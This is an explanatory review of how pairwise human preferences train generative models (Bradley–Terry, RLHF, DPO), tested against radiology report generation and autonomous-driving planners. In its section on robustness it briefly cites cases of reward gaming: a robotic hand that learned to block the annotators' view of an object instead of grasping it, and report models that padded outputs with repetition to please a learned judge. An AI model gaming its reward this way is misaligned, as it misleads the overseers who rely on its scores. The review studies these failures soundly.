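# Can pairwise human preferences train generative models for safety-critical use?

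## How pairwise choices train a model, and what high-stakes use requires

Preference training is a family of methods that use human choices between pairs of outputs to adjust a generative model, a program that produces text, images or movements. A person, called an annotator, sees two outputs for the same input and picks the better one. Each recorded pick is a pairwise preference. Developers collect thousands of these preferences and adjust the model until it produces more of what annotators picked. The methods became standard for chatbots, where a poor answer mostly wastes the reader's time. Researchers have since applied them to medicine, driving, public health and flight, where a poor output can injure someone. Whether pairwise preferences can make a model reliable enough for such work is disputed.

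The statistics used to learn from pairwise choices date from 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a model of comparative judgement. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula that is now most widely used. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined that formula with modern neural networks. Contractors compared pairs of one-to-two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious reward formula. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT.

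### Recording a choice

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. To save time, the team had each contractor rank four to nine outputs per prompt, then extracted every pair the ranking implied, which gave 6 pairs from four outputs and 36 from nine. Contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun's (2026) survey of the statistics involved, uses an example from PRISM, a collection of human feedback on chatbots. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised the user to check a current source. The annotator preferred the longer answer. The stored record contains the prompt, the two answers and which one was chosen, but not the reason for the choice. The annotator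 may have rewarded the correct name, the caution or simply the length, and a model trained on many such pairs will learn whichever of these best predicts the choices.

Some interfaces ask annotators how much better the winner is. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on training with human feedback, Lambert describes an eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models. He adds that almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. This matters little for a chatbot, but in a hospital it means that a response rejected for a clumsy sentence is treated the same as one rejected for a tenfold overdose, since each counts as one lost comparison.

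The annotators' instructions also matter. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could have marked the same pair in opposite ways.

### Turning choices into scores

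The Bradley–Terry model converts a pile of choices into a score for each output. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of output $y$ on prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator chooses $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two outputs have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1.1 gives the higher-scoring output a chance of $1/(1+0.33)$, or 75%, which is odds of three to one. A difference of 2.2 gives 90%, and 4.6 gives 99%. Elo chess ratings use the same arithmetic to estimate the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their ratings.

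A reward model is a neural network that estimates $r$. Developers usually take a language model, remove its final layer and substitute one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the data, where $y_w$ is the winner of a pair and $y_l$ the loser. The quantity shrinks as the winner's score rises above the loser's. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four-fifths of their contractors and tested them on the rest, the models predicted 69.6% of the unseen contractors' choices, against 72.4% for the contractors who had supplied the training data.

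The formula uses only differences between scores, so the choices cannot determine the scores themselves. Scores of 3.1 and 2.0 predict a 75% preference, and so do 103.1 and 102.0. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that two score functions $r$ and $r'$ predict identical choices whenever $r(x,y)-r'(x,y)=f(x)$, where $f$ is any function of the prompt alone. The shift can differ between prompts because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. Developers therefore choose a zero point by convention. For InstructGPT, it was the average score of answers that contractors had written.

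When a reward model is trained on pairwise choices, no score marks the line between safe and unsafe answers. If both candidate answers to a question about a child's paracetamol dose are dangerous, the annotator still picks one, and the reward model correctly learns that it is the better of the two. A threshold below which the system withholds its output therefore has to come from some other measurement.

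The formula also assumes that people's choices follow a particular pattern, and they may not. If annotators choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each time with 75% probability, no three scores can reproduce those choices. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% everywhere. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that, in general, training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the annotators' real choice probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the data. Pairs that annotators seldom see therefore have little influence on the fit, which is a problem if dangerous outputs are also rare.

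Comparisons can mislead even when every annotator is honest and consistent. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Option A always has a value of 1. Option B is worth 10, but annotators recognise this in only 40% of cases and otherwise rate it at 0. Option A wins most of the comparisons, although B is worth more on average. This example concerns an overlooked benefit, but the same reasoning applies to a rare harm. A style of answer might be slightly better than its rival in 99 cases out of 100 and disastrous in the hundredth, with nothing in the prompt to distinguish the disastrous case. It would win 99% of its comparisons and earn a score 4.6 points higher than its rival's, however severe the disaster was.

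Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) proved in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* that if an annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula, an ideally trained reward model reproduces that annotator's distribution of preferences over outputs, up to a constant. A simulation with 32,768 comparisons supported this result. When the simulated annotators followed a different rule from the one that training assumed, the resulting models were poorly tuned. Even with perfect data and an annotator who follows the formula, the reward model's scores track safety only as well as the annotator's preferences do.

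### Turning scores into behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the generative model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it produces output $y$ for prompt $x$. The first term is the average score of the model's outputs on prompts from a collection $D$. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, the version before preference training. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence counts against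 the score.

The penalty exists because the reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those annotators saw. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the model may drift away from the reference and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Casper and colleagues note that language models trained without it often produce nonsensical text.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

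where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal training multiplies the old probability of each output by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. For two outputs whose scores differ by 1.1, the odds between them change threefold if $\beta=1$ and about 60,000-fold if $\beta=0.1$. So a dangerous output that scores 1.1 below a safe one becomes rarer, perhaps vastly rarer, but its probability never reaches zero. By the same arithmetic, a dangerous output that the reward model mistakenly puts 1.1 points ahead becomes that much more common. Real training only approximates this solution, and the errors of the approximation come on top.

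Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without a separate reward model. They rearrange the solution so that the score stands alone:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible output, which makes it expensive to estimate. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is precisely the kind of shift that choices cannot detect, and it cancels when one subtracts the loser's score from the winner's. What remains is a loss that refers only to the model in training and its reference:

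$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The collection $D$ now holds preference pairs, and each fraction compares an output's current probability with its probability under the reference model. At the start of training both fractions equal 1, $\sigma$ gives 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta=0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the preferred output while halving that of the rejected one, the expression inside $\sigma$ rises to 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two fractions, so it can fall while both outputs become less likely. The probability removed from them then goes to outputs that no annotator judged.

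Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as RLHF on sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, on tasks where an error would not have hurt anyone.

### What "safety-critical", "robust" and "explainable" mean

A use is safety-critical when an error in the system's output can kill or injure someone, either directly or through a person who relies on it. The term describes the use rather than the model, so a machine-written summary of a lung scan can be safety-critical on a ward but harmless in a classroom exercise. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to mark outputs as "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how the text would eventually be used. A hospital or a carmaker knows the use, so it can write down what counts as a failure. The failure rate is then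 the share of outputs that are unsafe or materially wrong on that written criterion.

A trained model can be called "robust" in several senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. One sense is robustness to wrong labels, which means that training still works when the data include choices the annotators would take back on careful reflection. Christiano and colleagues added a crude protection by assuming that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted probability of a choice never exceeds 95%, however large the difference in score, so one absurd label cannot shift the scores much. Later researchers have designed more refined training losses that tolerate wrong labels.

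Robustness to unfamiliar inputs means behaving well on cases unlike the training data, and correct labels do not guarantee it. Casper and colleagues class this problem as a fundamental limit of RLHF, meaning that only a different method could fully overcome it. A reward model can fit entirely correct labels by relying on an incidental feature of the examples. The generative model can also go wrong in deployment even if every reward it received in training was right.

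Robustness to optimisation pressure means that real quality keeps rising as training pushes the score up. Over-optimisation occurs when quality falls while the score climbs. Casper and colleagues cite an early case in which researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object by showing annotators flat images of a three-dimensional scene. The hand learned to move into the annotators' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object, which looked the same in the images.

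Explainability likewise covers two separate questions. The first is why annotators chose as they did, including what instructions they received and which quality of the output decided their choice. The second is which features of an output change the trained reward model's score. The two explanations can differ. Annotators may sincerely say that they chose the more accurate outputs, but if those outputs also happened to be longer, the reward model may score longer outputs higher. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the many things that a single score compresses. He also points out that outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model reflects the instructions its annotators received, because companies keep that part of the process closed.

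### What it costs to show that failures are rare

Suppose that a developer tests a system on $n$ independent cases and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. A hundred trials without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3%, and 3,000 rule out rates above 0.1%. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

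Someone has to judge each of those 30,000 trials, which would take 25 to 42 hours at the pace of the contractors who watched Atari clips, but 2,500 hours if a doctor needs five minutes to check each short report. The calculation also assumes that test cases come from the same stream as cases in actual use, and that judges notice every failure. The second assumption is generous, because Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checking machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time. If judges catch only half of all failures, 30,000 clean verdicts support a bound of only 2 in 10,000, and the developer needs 60,000 to get back to 1 in 10,000.

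Win rates cannot replace such trials. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but that figure does not show whether the preferred model fails once in a hundred answers or once in ten thousand. The contractors also flagged problems such as harmful advice and violent content. Ouyang and colleagues report that these flags were too rare to reveal any statistically significant differences between their models.

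European law turns some of these concerns into duties. Article 10 of the 2024 EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and to take measures against them. The article explicitly covers annotation and labelling, so it would seem to apply to preference records. Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations deploying them to interpret their output and use it appropriately, which is less demanding than requiring an account of what drives a reward model. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, including resilience to errors and to tampering with training data. None of these articles sets a numerical failure rate. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law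 Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

### The dispute over preference as a target

Researchers disagree about how far preference training can serve safety-critical uses. Some hold that comparisons capture expertise which people cannot write down. Christiano and colleagues designed their method for tasks in which a person can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it, and Lambert observes that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. A radiologist's skill at reading scans is knowledge of this sort, and a written rule would lose much of it. Others would use comparisons only alongside explicit safety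 requirements and independent checks. Casper and colleagues come closest to this view. They call RLHF useful but incomplete and want developers to layer several safety measures that fail in different ways, though they concede that such measures may be hard to find because many of RLHF's problems are common to machine learning. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preference as the target. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a preference can itself be unacceptable, so a system should meet normative standards that fit its social role and that its stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on. They do allow reward learning in narrow contexts where people readily trade one value against another and face no sharp practical or moral dilemma, such as buying groceries or solving maths homework. Much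 of the disagreement over medical or driving systems is about whether they meet that condition. A program that drafts scan reports is narrow in scope, but every draft weighs the risk of a missed tumour against that of a needless biopsy, and it is far from clear that doctors and patients would agree on how to weigh one risk against the other.

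## Radiology reports and training against a known error

Vision–language models, which take an image as input and produce text, can draft chest X-ray reports. This is a favourable test for preference training, because radiologists can name one of the models' common errors in advance. Many of the models compare the patient's X-ray with an earlier scan that was not in their input. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, used DPO to suppress these comparisons. They believe they were the first to apply DPO to a medical vision–language model.

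The error comes from the training text. Many report models learn from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 227,835 chest X-ray studies from a Boston hospital, each with a radiologist's report. The radiologists often had the patient's earlier scans and described what had changed. In the 1,383 studies that Banerjee and colleagues kept for testing, a keyword search flagged 41% of report lines as references to an earlier exam. A model trained to predict the next word of such reports learns to write "unchanged" just as it learns "no pneumothorax", although it has no earlier image to compare.

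An invented comparison such as "There has been interval increase in right-sided opacity" could make a doctor treat a long-standing shadow as a new problem, and a radiologist who suspects the line has to spend time checking it. One such as "cardiac size is unchanged" doesn't tell the doctor whether the heart is enlarged, which the doctor needs to know. The problem persists in recent models. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three thoracic radiologists read reports on 478 emergency patients. Between 5% and 17% of the reports from four open-source models contained information that a single frontal X-ray cannot supply, a category that covers comparisons with earlier scans, patient history and unsupported measurements.

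### Editing reports into pairs

Banerjee and colleagues took 20,000 MIMIC-CXR reports that contained the letters "compar", as in "compared", and had the language model GPT-4 sort every line. Lines without a comparison stayed as they were. GPT-4 rewrote lines that mixed a comparison with a current finding, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". The team dropped lines that had no useful content without the earlier scan. They paired each edited report, as the preferred version, with the radiologist's original, as the rejected one. After exclusions, 19,806 pairs remained. The rejected reports were bad examples only because the model did not have the earlier scan, which the radiologists usually had.

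Ordinary DPO compares the probabilities of whole reports, so it gives a correct sentence about the ribs as much weight as the offending comparison. To concentrate training on the comparison, the team replaced $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ in the DPO loss with a weighted sum over the pieces of the report:

$$f(\pi,y,x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

$y_i$ is the $i$-th piece of text. Its weight $w_i$ is 1 if the piece involves an earlier exam and $\gamma$ if it does not. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary DPO, $\gamma=0.5$ halves the weight of the pieces that don't involve an earlier exam, and $\gamma=0$ gives them no weight.

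The team compared all three versions with the original model and with a model trained only to imitate the edited reports. In the table below, the first two columns of results come from automatic measurements on the 1,383 test studies. RadCliQ is a score designed to match radiologists' opinion of a report, and lower values are better. The last two columns come from 33 studies that a radiologist or radiology resident read without knowing which model wrote which report.

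| Training | Flagged lines per report | RadCliQ | Lines counted by readers | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.34 | 1.39 | 0.97 | 64% |
| Imitation of edited reports | 1.28 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 61% |
| DPO, $\gamma=1$ | 0.42 | 1.34 | 0.52 | 64% |
| DPO, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.28 | 1.42 | 0.30 | 85% |
| DPO, $\gamma=0$ | 0.39 | 1.36 | 0.39 | 70% |

DPO cut references to earlier exams by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, according to an automatic count. That count is rough because its 43 search terms include "lower", which also matches harmless mentions of a lower lobe. The readers' counts fell by a factor of 1.9 to 3.2, so the improvement is real but probably smaller than the automatic figure.

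Even in the best case, the training removed most of the error it targeted without reducing the share of reports with major errors, which the study defines as discrepancies from the original report that would probably affect the patient's treatment. The readers found major errors in 21 of the original model's 33 reports and in the same number from ordinary DPO. With $\gamma=0.5$, the setting that removed the most comparisons, they found major errors in 28 of 33. Banerjee and colleagues describe this as a slight loss of accuracy. With so few reports the difference could be chance, but a rise from 64% to 85% is not slight if it is real.

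Banerjee and colleagues also conclude that better data alone cannot remove references to earlier exams, since imitating the edited reports barely reduced them. Their audit weakens that conclusion. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references, leaving an average of 1.2 flagged lines in each edited report, and the model that imitated those reports produced 1.3. It may have copied the references that remained. DPO learned from the contrast between the originals, with 3.0 flagged lines, and the edited versions, with 1.2, and it ended up well below both. This is useful because it means the preferred examples need not be clean. Whether clean examples would have made DPO unnecessary remains open. When Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a report model at NVIDIA, described in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, they chose to clean the data, instructing a language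 model to remove all references to earlier exams from about 100,000 training reports.

### Random reports and retrieved images

Later researchers used preference pairs to make reports more accurate in general, rather than to correct a particular error. In *Random Direct Preference Optimization for Radiography Report Generation*, Samokhin, Shirokikh and colleagues (2025) paired each patient's true report with that of another patient drawn at random from the same training batch. Both reports are full of the same stock phrases, so they differ mostly in the findings they describe, which may be why the method works. Some pairs must be uninformative, since two healthy patients can have reports that are equally true of both.

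The team applied the method to five existing models and tested them on MIMIC-CXR and on CheXpert Plus, a Stanford collection of 223,228 X-ray and report pairs. They inverted the RadCliQ score so that higher is better. All ten scores rose by 0.004 to 0.047, from starting values of 0.57 to 0.91, and nine of the gains were statistically significant. On IU X-Ray, a smaller Indiana collection with a different reporting style, the score fell for three of the five models, including MAIRA-2, the strongest of them.

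A radiologist with 15 years' experience then compared 100 pairs of reports from one model before and after training. The radiologist preferred the new report in 33 cases and the old one in 7, and called the other 60 ties. These are human preferences, but they came after training and did not shape the model. Like any win rate, the result does not show how many reports were safe to use. One new report that Samokhin and colleagues present as an improvement is worrying. It dropped the old report's comparison with a previous radiograph, but it described both a large right pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and a small to moderate one on the same side in a single sentence.

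*Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses of such pairs. One is that if the preferred report is a radiologist's and the rejected one is a model's, they differ in wording as well as in facts, and the model can learn the wording. The team therefore used a medical text parser to list the findings that the model had missed, invented or wrongly denied. GPT-4o then wrote a preferred report with the radiologist's facts in the original model's phrasing.

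The other weakness is that a model can learn which text usually wins without looking at the image. To counter this, the team searched the training data for a second X-ray that the model's mistaken report would describe correctly. With $x_1$ and $y_1$ for the original X-ray and its correct report, and $x_2$ and $y_2$ for the retrieved X-ray and the mistaken report, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x_1,y_1,y_2)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x_2,y_2,y_1)$$

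where the second item in each bracket is the preferred report. The winner changes when the image changes, so no fixed liking for one text can satisfy both terms.

Hu and colleagues measured accuracy over 14 chest abnormalities with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and invented findings. Their method raised the F1 of RADAR, a strong recent model, from 0.627 to 0.654 on MIMIC-CXR and from 0.546 to 0.580 on IU X-Ray, which they had kept out of training. On their own collection of endoscopy reports, a simpler model's score for telling normal from abnormal rose from 0.798 to 0.852. To isolate the effect of the second image, they trained the simpler model on MIMIC-CXR with and without it. An F1 score that weights all 14 abnormalities equally rose from 0.389 to 0.420 without the second image and to 0.437 with it, so about a third of the gain came from that image. All of these scores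 were computed automatically.

### Constructed pairs and human choices

These studies constructed their training pairs instead of having radiologists choose between two reports. Banerjee and colleagues worked out an editing rule with radiologists and had GPT-4 apply it. Samokhin and colleagues always labelled the true report as preferred, and Hu and colleagues used the facts in the radiologist's report to decide which report was preferred. Engineers likewise construct pairs from driving rules.

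Cost is the main reason for using automatic metrics in place of radiologists' preferences. In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) say that collecting these preferences at scale is prohibitively expensive, so they rank reports with an automatic metric. *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) also uses automatic metrics, but describes them as representing radiologists' varying preferences. In this literature, "preference" can therefore refer to a metric's ranking rather than a person's choice.

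Constructed pairs have an advantage for safety because the reason one report wins is known and anyone can check it. But success with them is evidence that DPO can teach a model a written rule, and little evidence of what radiologists' own choices would teach it. A radiologist choosing between two drafts might well pick the one with the right diagnosis and overlook an invented comparison, and training would then reinforce the invented comparison too.

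### Errors that nobody listed

Preference pairs that target one error cannot be expected to correct others. Hein and colleagues ranked reports by their general agreement with radiologists' reports, which themselves contain comparisons with earlier scans. In an example they chose to show the benefits of training, the improved model correctly added two small effusions but still called the heart "enlarged but stable", with no earlier scan to support "stable".

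Omissions are harder to notice than invented comparisons. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists re-read X-rays from the Stanford collection. At least one of them saw an enlarged heart in 32 cases, and the original report did not mention it in 14 of those. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the figure was 21 of 55. Doctors in intensive care often order an X-ray to check the position of a tube, and the radiologist may not bother to record a mildly enlarged heart. If developers build preference pairs from these reports, they mark the version without the finding as preferred, and DPO trains the model to leave it out.

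Editing can add to the problem. GPT-4 marked 11% of the lines in Banerjee and colleagues' training reports for deletion, including lines like "Heart size is stable", so some preferred reports may not have mentioned the heart. The readers counted major errors without separating omissions from false findings, so their count cannot show whether the model learned to leave more out.

Kobayashi and colleagues propose a correction for omissions. They had a language model write two versions of each report, one with a given finding and one without. Suppose that 50 of 100 X-rays show an enlarged heart but only 35 reports mention it. Ordinary DPO would favour silence on the other 65, including 15 where the heart is enlarged. The corrected loss is

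$$R=\alpha R_p^{+}-\alpha R_p^{-}+R_X^{-}$$

where $\alpha$ is the true share of X-rays with the finding, here 0.5. $R_X^{-}$ is the average loss for favouring silence over all 100 X-rays, and $R_p^{-}$ is the same loss over the 35 known cases. Scaling the second by $\alpha$ and subtracting it cancels the contribution of all 50 enlarged hearts, which leaves only the X-rays where silence is right. $R_p^{+}$ is the loss for favouring the mention in the known cases.

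The arithmetic works only if the 35 reported hearts resemble the 15 unreported ones. When the researchers deleted findings at random, the correction kept the model's detection rate at about 76% even at the highest deletion rate, while ordinary DPO's rate fell steadily. On 500 real X-rays labelled by five radiologists, the correction recovered more omitted findings overall than ordinary DPO, although the researchers say the sample is too small for certainty. It brought no gain for enlarged hearts, which had the highest omission rate in the researchers' audit, because radiologists do not omit them at random.

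### Automatic scores and human readers

Most of the gains above are on automatic metrics, which compare a model's report with the one a radiologist wrote. If the radiologist left out an enlarged heart, a model that correctly reports it gets a lower score. Style also affects the score. According to *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), a model's report can score higher against one reference than another even when both references convey identical findings.

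The metrics also track serious error poorly in the one study here that measured both. Training the model to imitate the edited reports improved RadCliQ from 1.39 to 1.01, far more than any other training in Banerjee and colleagues' table, but the number of reports in which readers found major errors fell only from 21 to 20 of 33. DPO with $\gamma=0$ improved RadCliQ slightly, while the number of reports with major errors rose from 21 to 23. The readers saw only a small subset of the test studies, so this is weak evidence, but it does not support using the metric in place of a reader.

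Training on a metric can make reports worse. When Hein and colleagues used GREEN, a language-model judge of radiology reports, to rank their pairs and select the best DPO model, the average report grew from 56 words to 140, mostly through repetition. They reduced this mild over-optimisation by penalising length when selecting the model. Pairs ranked by BERTScore, a measure of text similarity with no medical content, then gave better diagnostic accuracy than pairs ranked by GREEN.

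Better metrics are possible. *CRIMSON* (2026) introduces one based on the observation that radiologists do not weigh all errors equally. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated two candidate reports for each of 100 cases, on a scale whose lowest grade includes "clinically dangerous". The metric's scores matched the radiologists' ratings almost as closely as those ratings matched one another. But the radiologists rated each report against a reference report, so both they and the metric could still miss a finding that was absent from the reference.

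Reader studies of preference-trained report models are scarce. Samokhin and colleagues' study, which used a single radiologist, seems to be the closest example from 2025 or 2026. No study appears to have had several radiologists compare such a model with its earlier version and count dangerous errors. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a blinded comparison in which six physicians split almost evenly between a model's reports and the originals, but it covered only 10 images and the model was trained with reinforcement learning.

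Lim and colleagues ran a study large enough and suitably designed to address the question, but they compared finished models rather than training methods. Their radiologists judged that 13.9% of the human-written reports contained an unacceptable and clinically significant miss. The rate was 5.3% for AIRead, a commercial model made by a company with which at least one author is affiliated, and between 16.8% and 43.0% for the four open-source models.

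## Driving, with human ratings and written safety rules

A generative planner is a model that uses a car's camera images, speed and route instruction to propose trajectories. A trajectory is a list of the car's future positions, often eight points covering four seconds. A driver stuck behind a parked van can wait or pull round it, so planners usually generate many trajectories and then select one. Some planners choose from a fixed list. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts recorded human driving into 8,192 typical trajectories. Its network gives each one a probability in the current scene, and the car follows the most probable. Diffusion planners start from random numbers and refine them in steps into a trajectory, so each fresh start can produce a different one. Training can make some trajectories more likely and others less likely in both designs, so developers can use the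 same methods they use to train text models.

Driving researchers, like those in radiology, use "preference" loosely. The robotaxi company Waymo has published human ratings of trajectories, but ratings are not pairwise choices. Other teams compute preferences from written safety rules.

### Why distance from a human path misleads

Most planners learn by imitation. Developers record a human driver and penalise the model for the distance between its trajectory and the driver's. The usual measure is average displacement error, the mean distance between matching points on the two trajectories.

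The distance between a planned trajectory and the human driver's is a poor measure of danger. Shang and colleagues point out that in an overtaking manoeuvre, a small drift from the human path can cause a collision but adds very little error. The error also doesn't depend on direction. If the car ahead brakes hard, a trajectory that stops two metres short of the human's is harmless, while one that stops two metres beyond it has the same error but may hit that car. A scene can also have several good answers, so a planner that sensibly brakes for a box on the road gets a bad score if the recorded driver steered round it.

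The recorded drive isn't always the best one available, either. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) applies a rule-based score to 317 million alternative paths and finds that 61% of scenes contain one that outscores the human's. The higher-scoring paths are mostly just quicker, since all but 160 of the 45,413 human drives that scored below 95 out of 100 lost weighted points only for making slow progress.

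### How Waymo's raters score a trajectory

Waymo has released a dataset built around human judgement of difficult driving scenes, and used it for a public competition in 2025. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 driving segments and gives their total length as about 12 hours, although at the stated 20 seconds each they would total about 22 hours. To show how rare such scenes are, the team searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Automatic filters kept 0.1% of the miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those. The often-quoted figure of 0.03% therefore covers all these situations together, and any one of them is rarer still. The situations include cyclists losing control, furniture on the road, drivers cutting in and uniformed people directing traffic.

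For each segment, a labeller finds the earliest moment when the critical event is visible. An existing model generates up to 64 trajectories from that point, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The labeller picks three, at least one of which must show good driving, and scores each from 0 to 10. Labellers start each trajectory at 10 points, then deduct 2 for driving unsafely, breaking traffic law or reacting too late, and 1 for braking unnecessarily or driving inefficiently. They can deduct more when several faults coincide. They can also watch each trajectory alongside the recorded movements of other road users, which the car could not have known in advance.

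In this procedure, a human applies a rubric. A score of 4 marks a trajectory as bad in itself, which a lost comparison does not. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible trajectory, and the best of the three never scored lower. But the deductions are mild. On the standard scale, a trajectory whose only fault is a safety violation scores 8, the same as a safe one that brakes needlessly and drives too slowly. A collision will often involve other faults and lose more points, but the scale doesn't guarantee this.

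### The rater feedback score

Raters can't assess every trajectory that every new planner produces, so Xu and colleagues compare each prediction with the three that people have already rated. They do this at 3 and at 5 seconds into the future. At each time, the prediction may lie a certain distance ahead of or behind the rated position, and a smaller distance to the side. Divide each actual distance by the one allowed, and let $d$ be the larger of the two ratios. If $d$ is at most 1, the prediction earns the rated trajectory's full score $s$. If $d$ is greater than 1, it earns

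$$s\times 0.1^{\,d-1}$$

A prediction twice as far away as allowed therefore gets a tenth of the score. The allowance is 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways at 3 seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres at 5 seconds. These allowances are halved at walking pace and reach their full size at about 40 km/h. The prediction is scored against each of the three rated trajectories and keeps the highest score. The rater feedback score is the average over the two times, and any result below 4 is raised to 4.

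Suppose a fast-moving car's predicted position is 1.5 metres to the side of a trajectory rated 10 after 3 seconds, but within the allowance after 5 seconds. The prediction scores $10\times0.1^{0.5}$, or 3.2, at the earlier time and 10 at the later one. If no other rated trajectory is closer, the overall score is 6.6.

The method improves on measuring distance from a single human path because it uses several good trajectories and some bad ones for comparison. Among 19 submissions to Waymo's public leaderboard, lower displacement error was only weakly associated with a higher rater score, and one planner with a highly competitive error of 2.8 metres had one of the worst rater scores. However, within the allowed deviation, the score is the same whichever direction a trajectory deviates in, so one that runs almost a metre closer to a cyclist than the trajectory raters approved still gets full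 marks.

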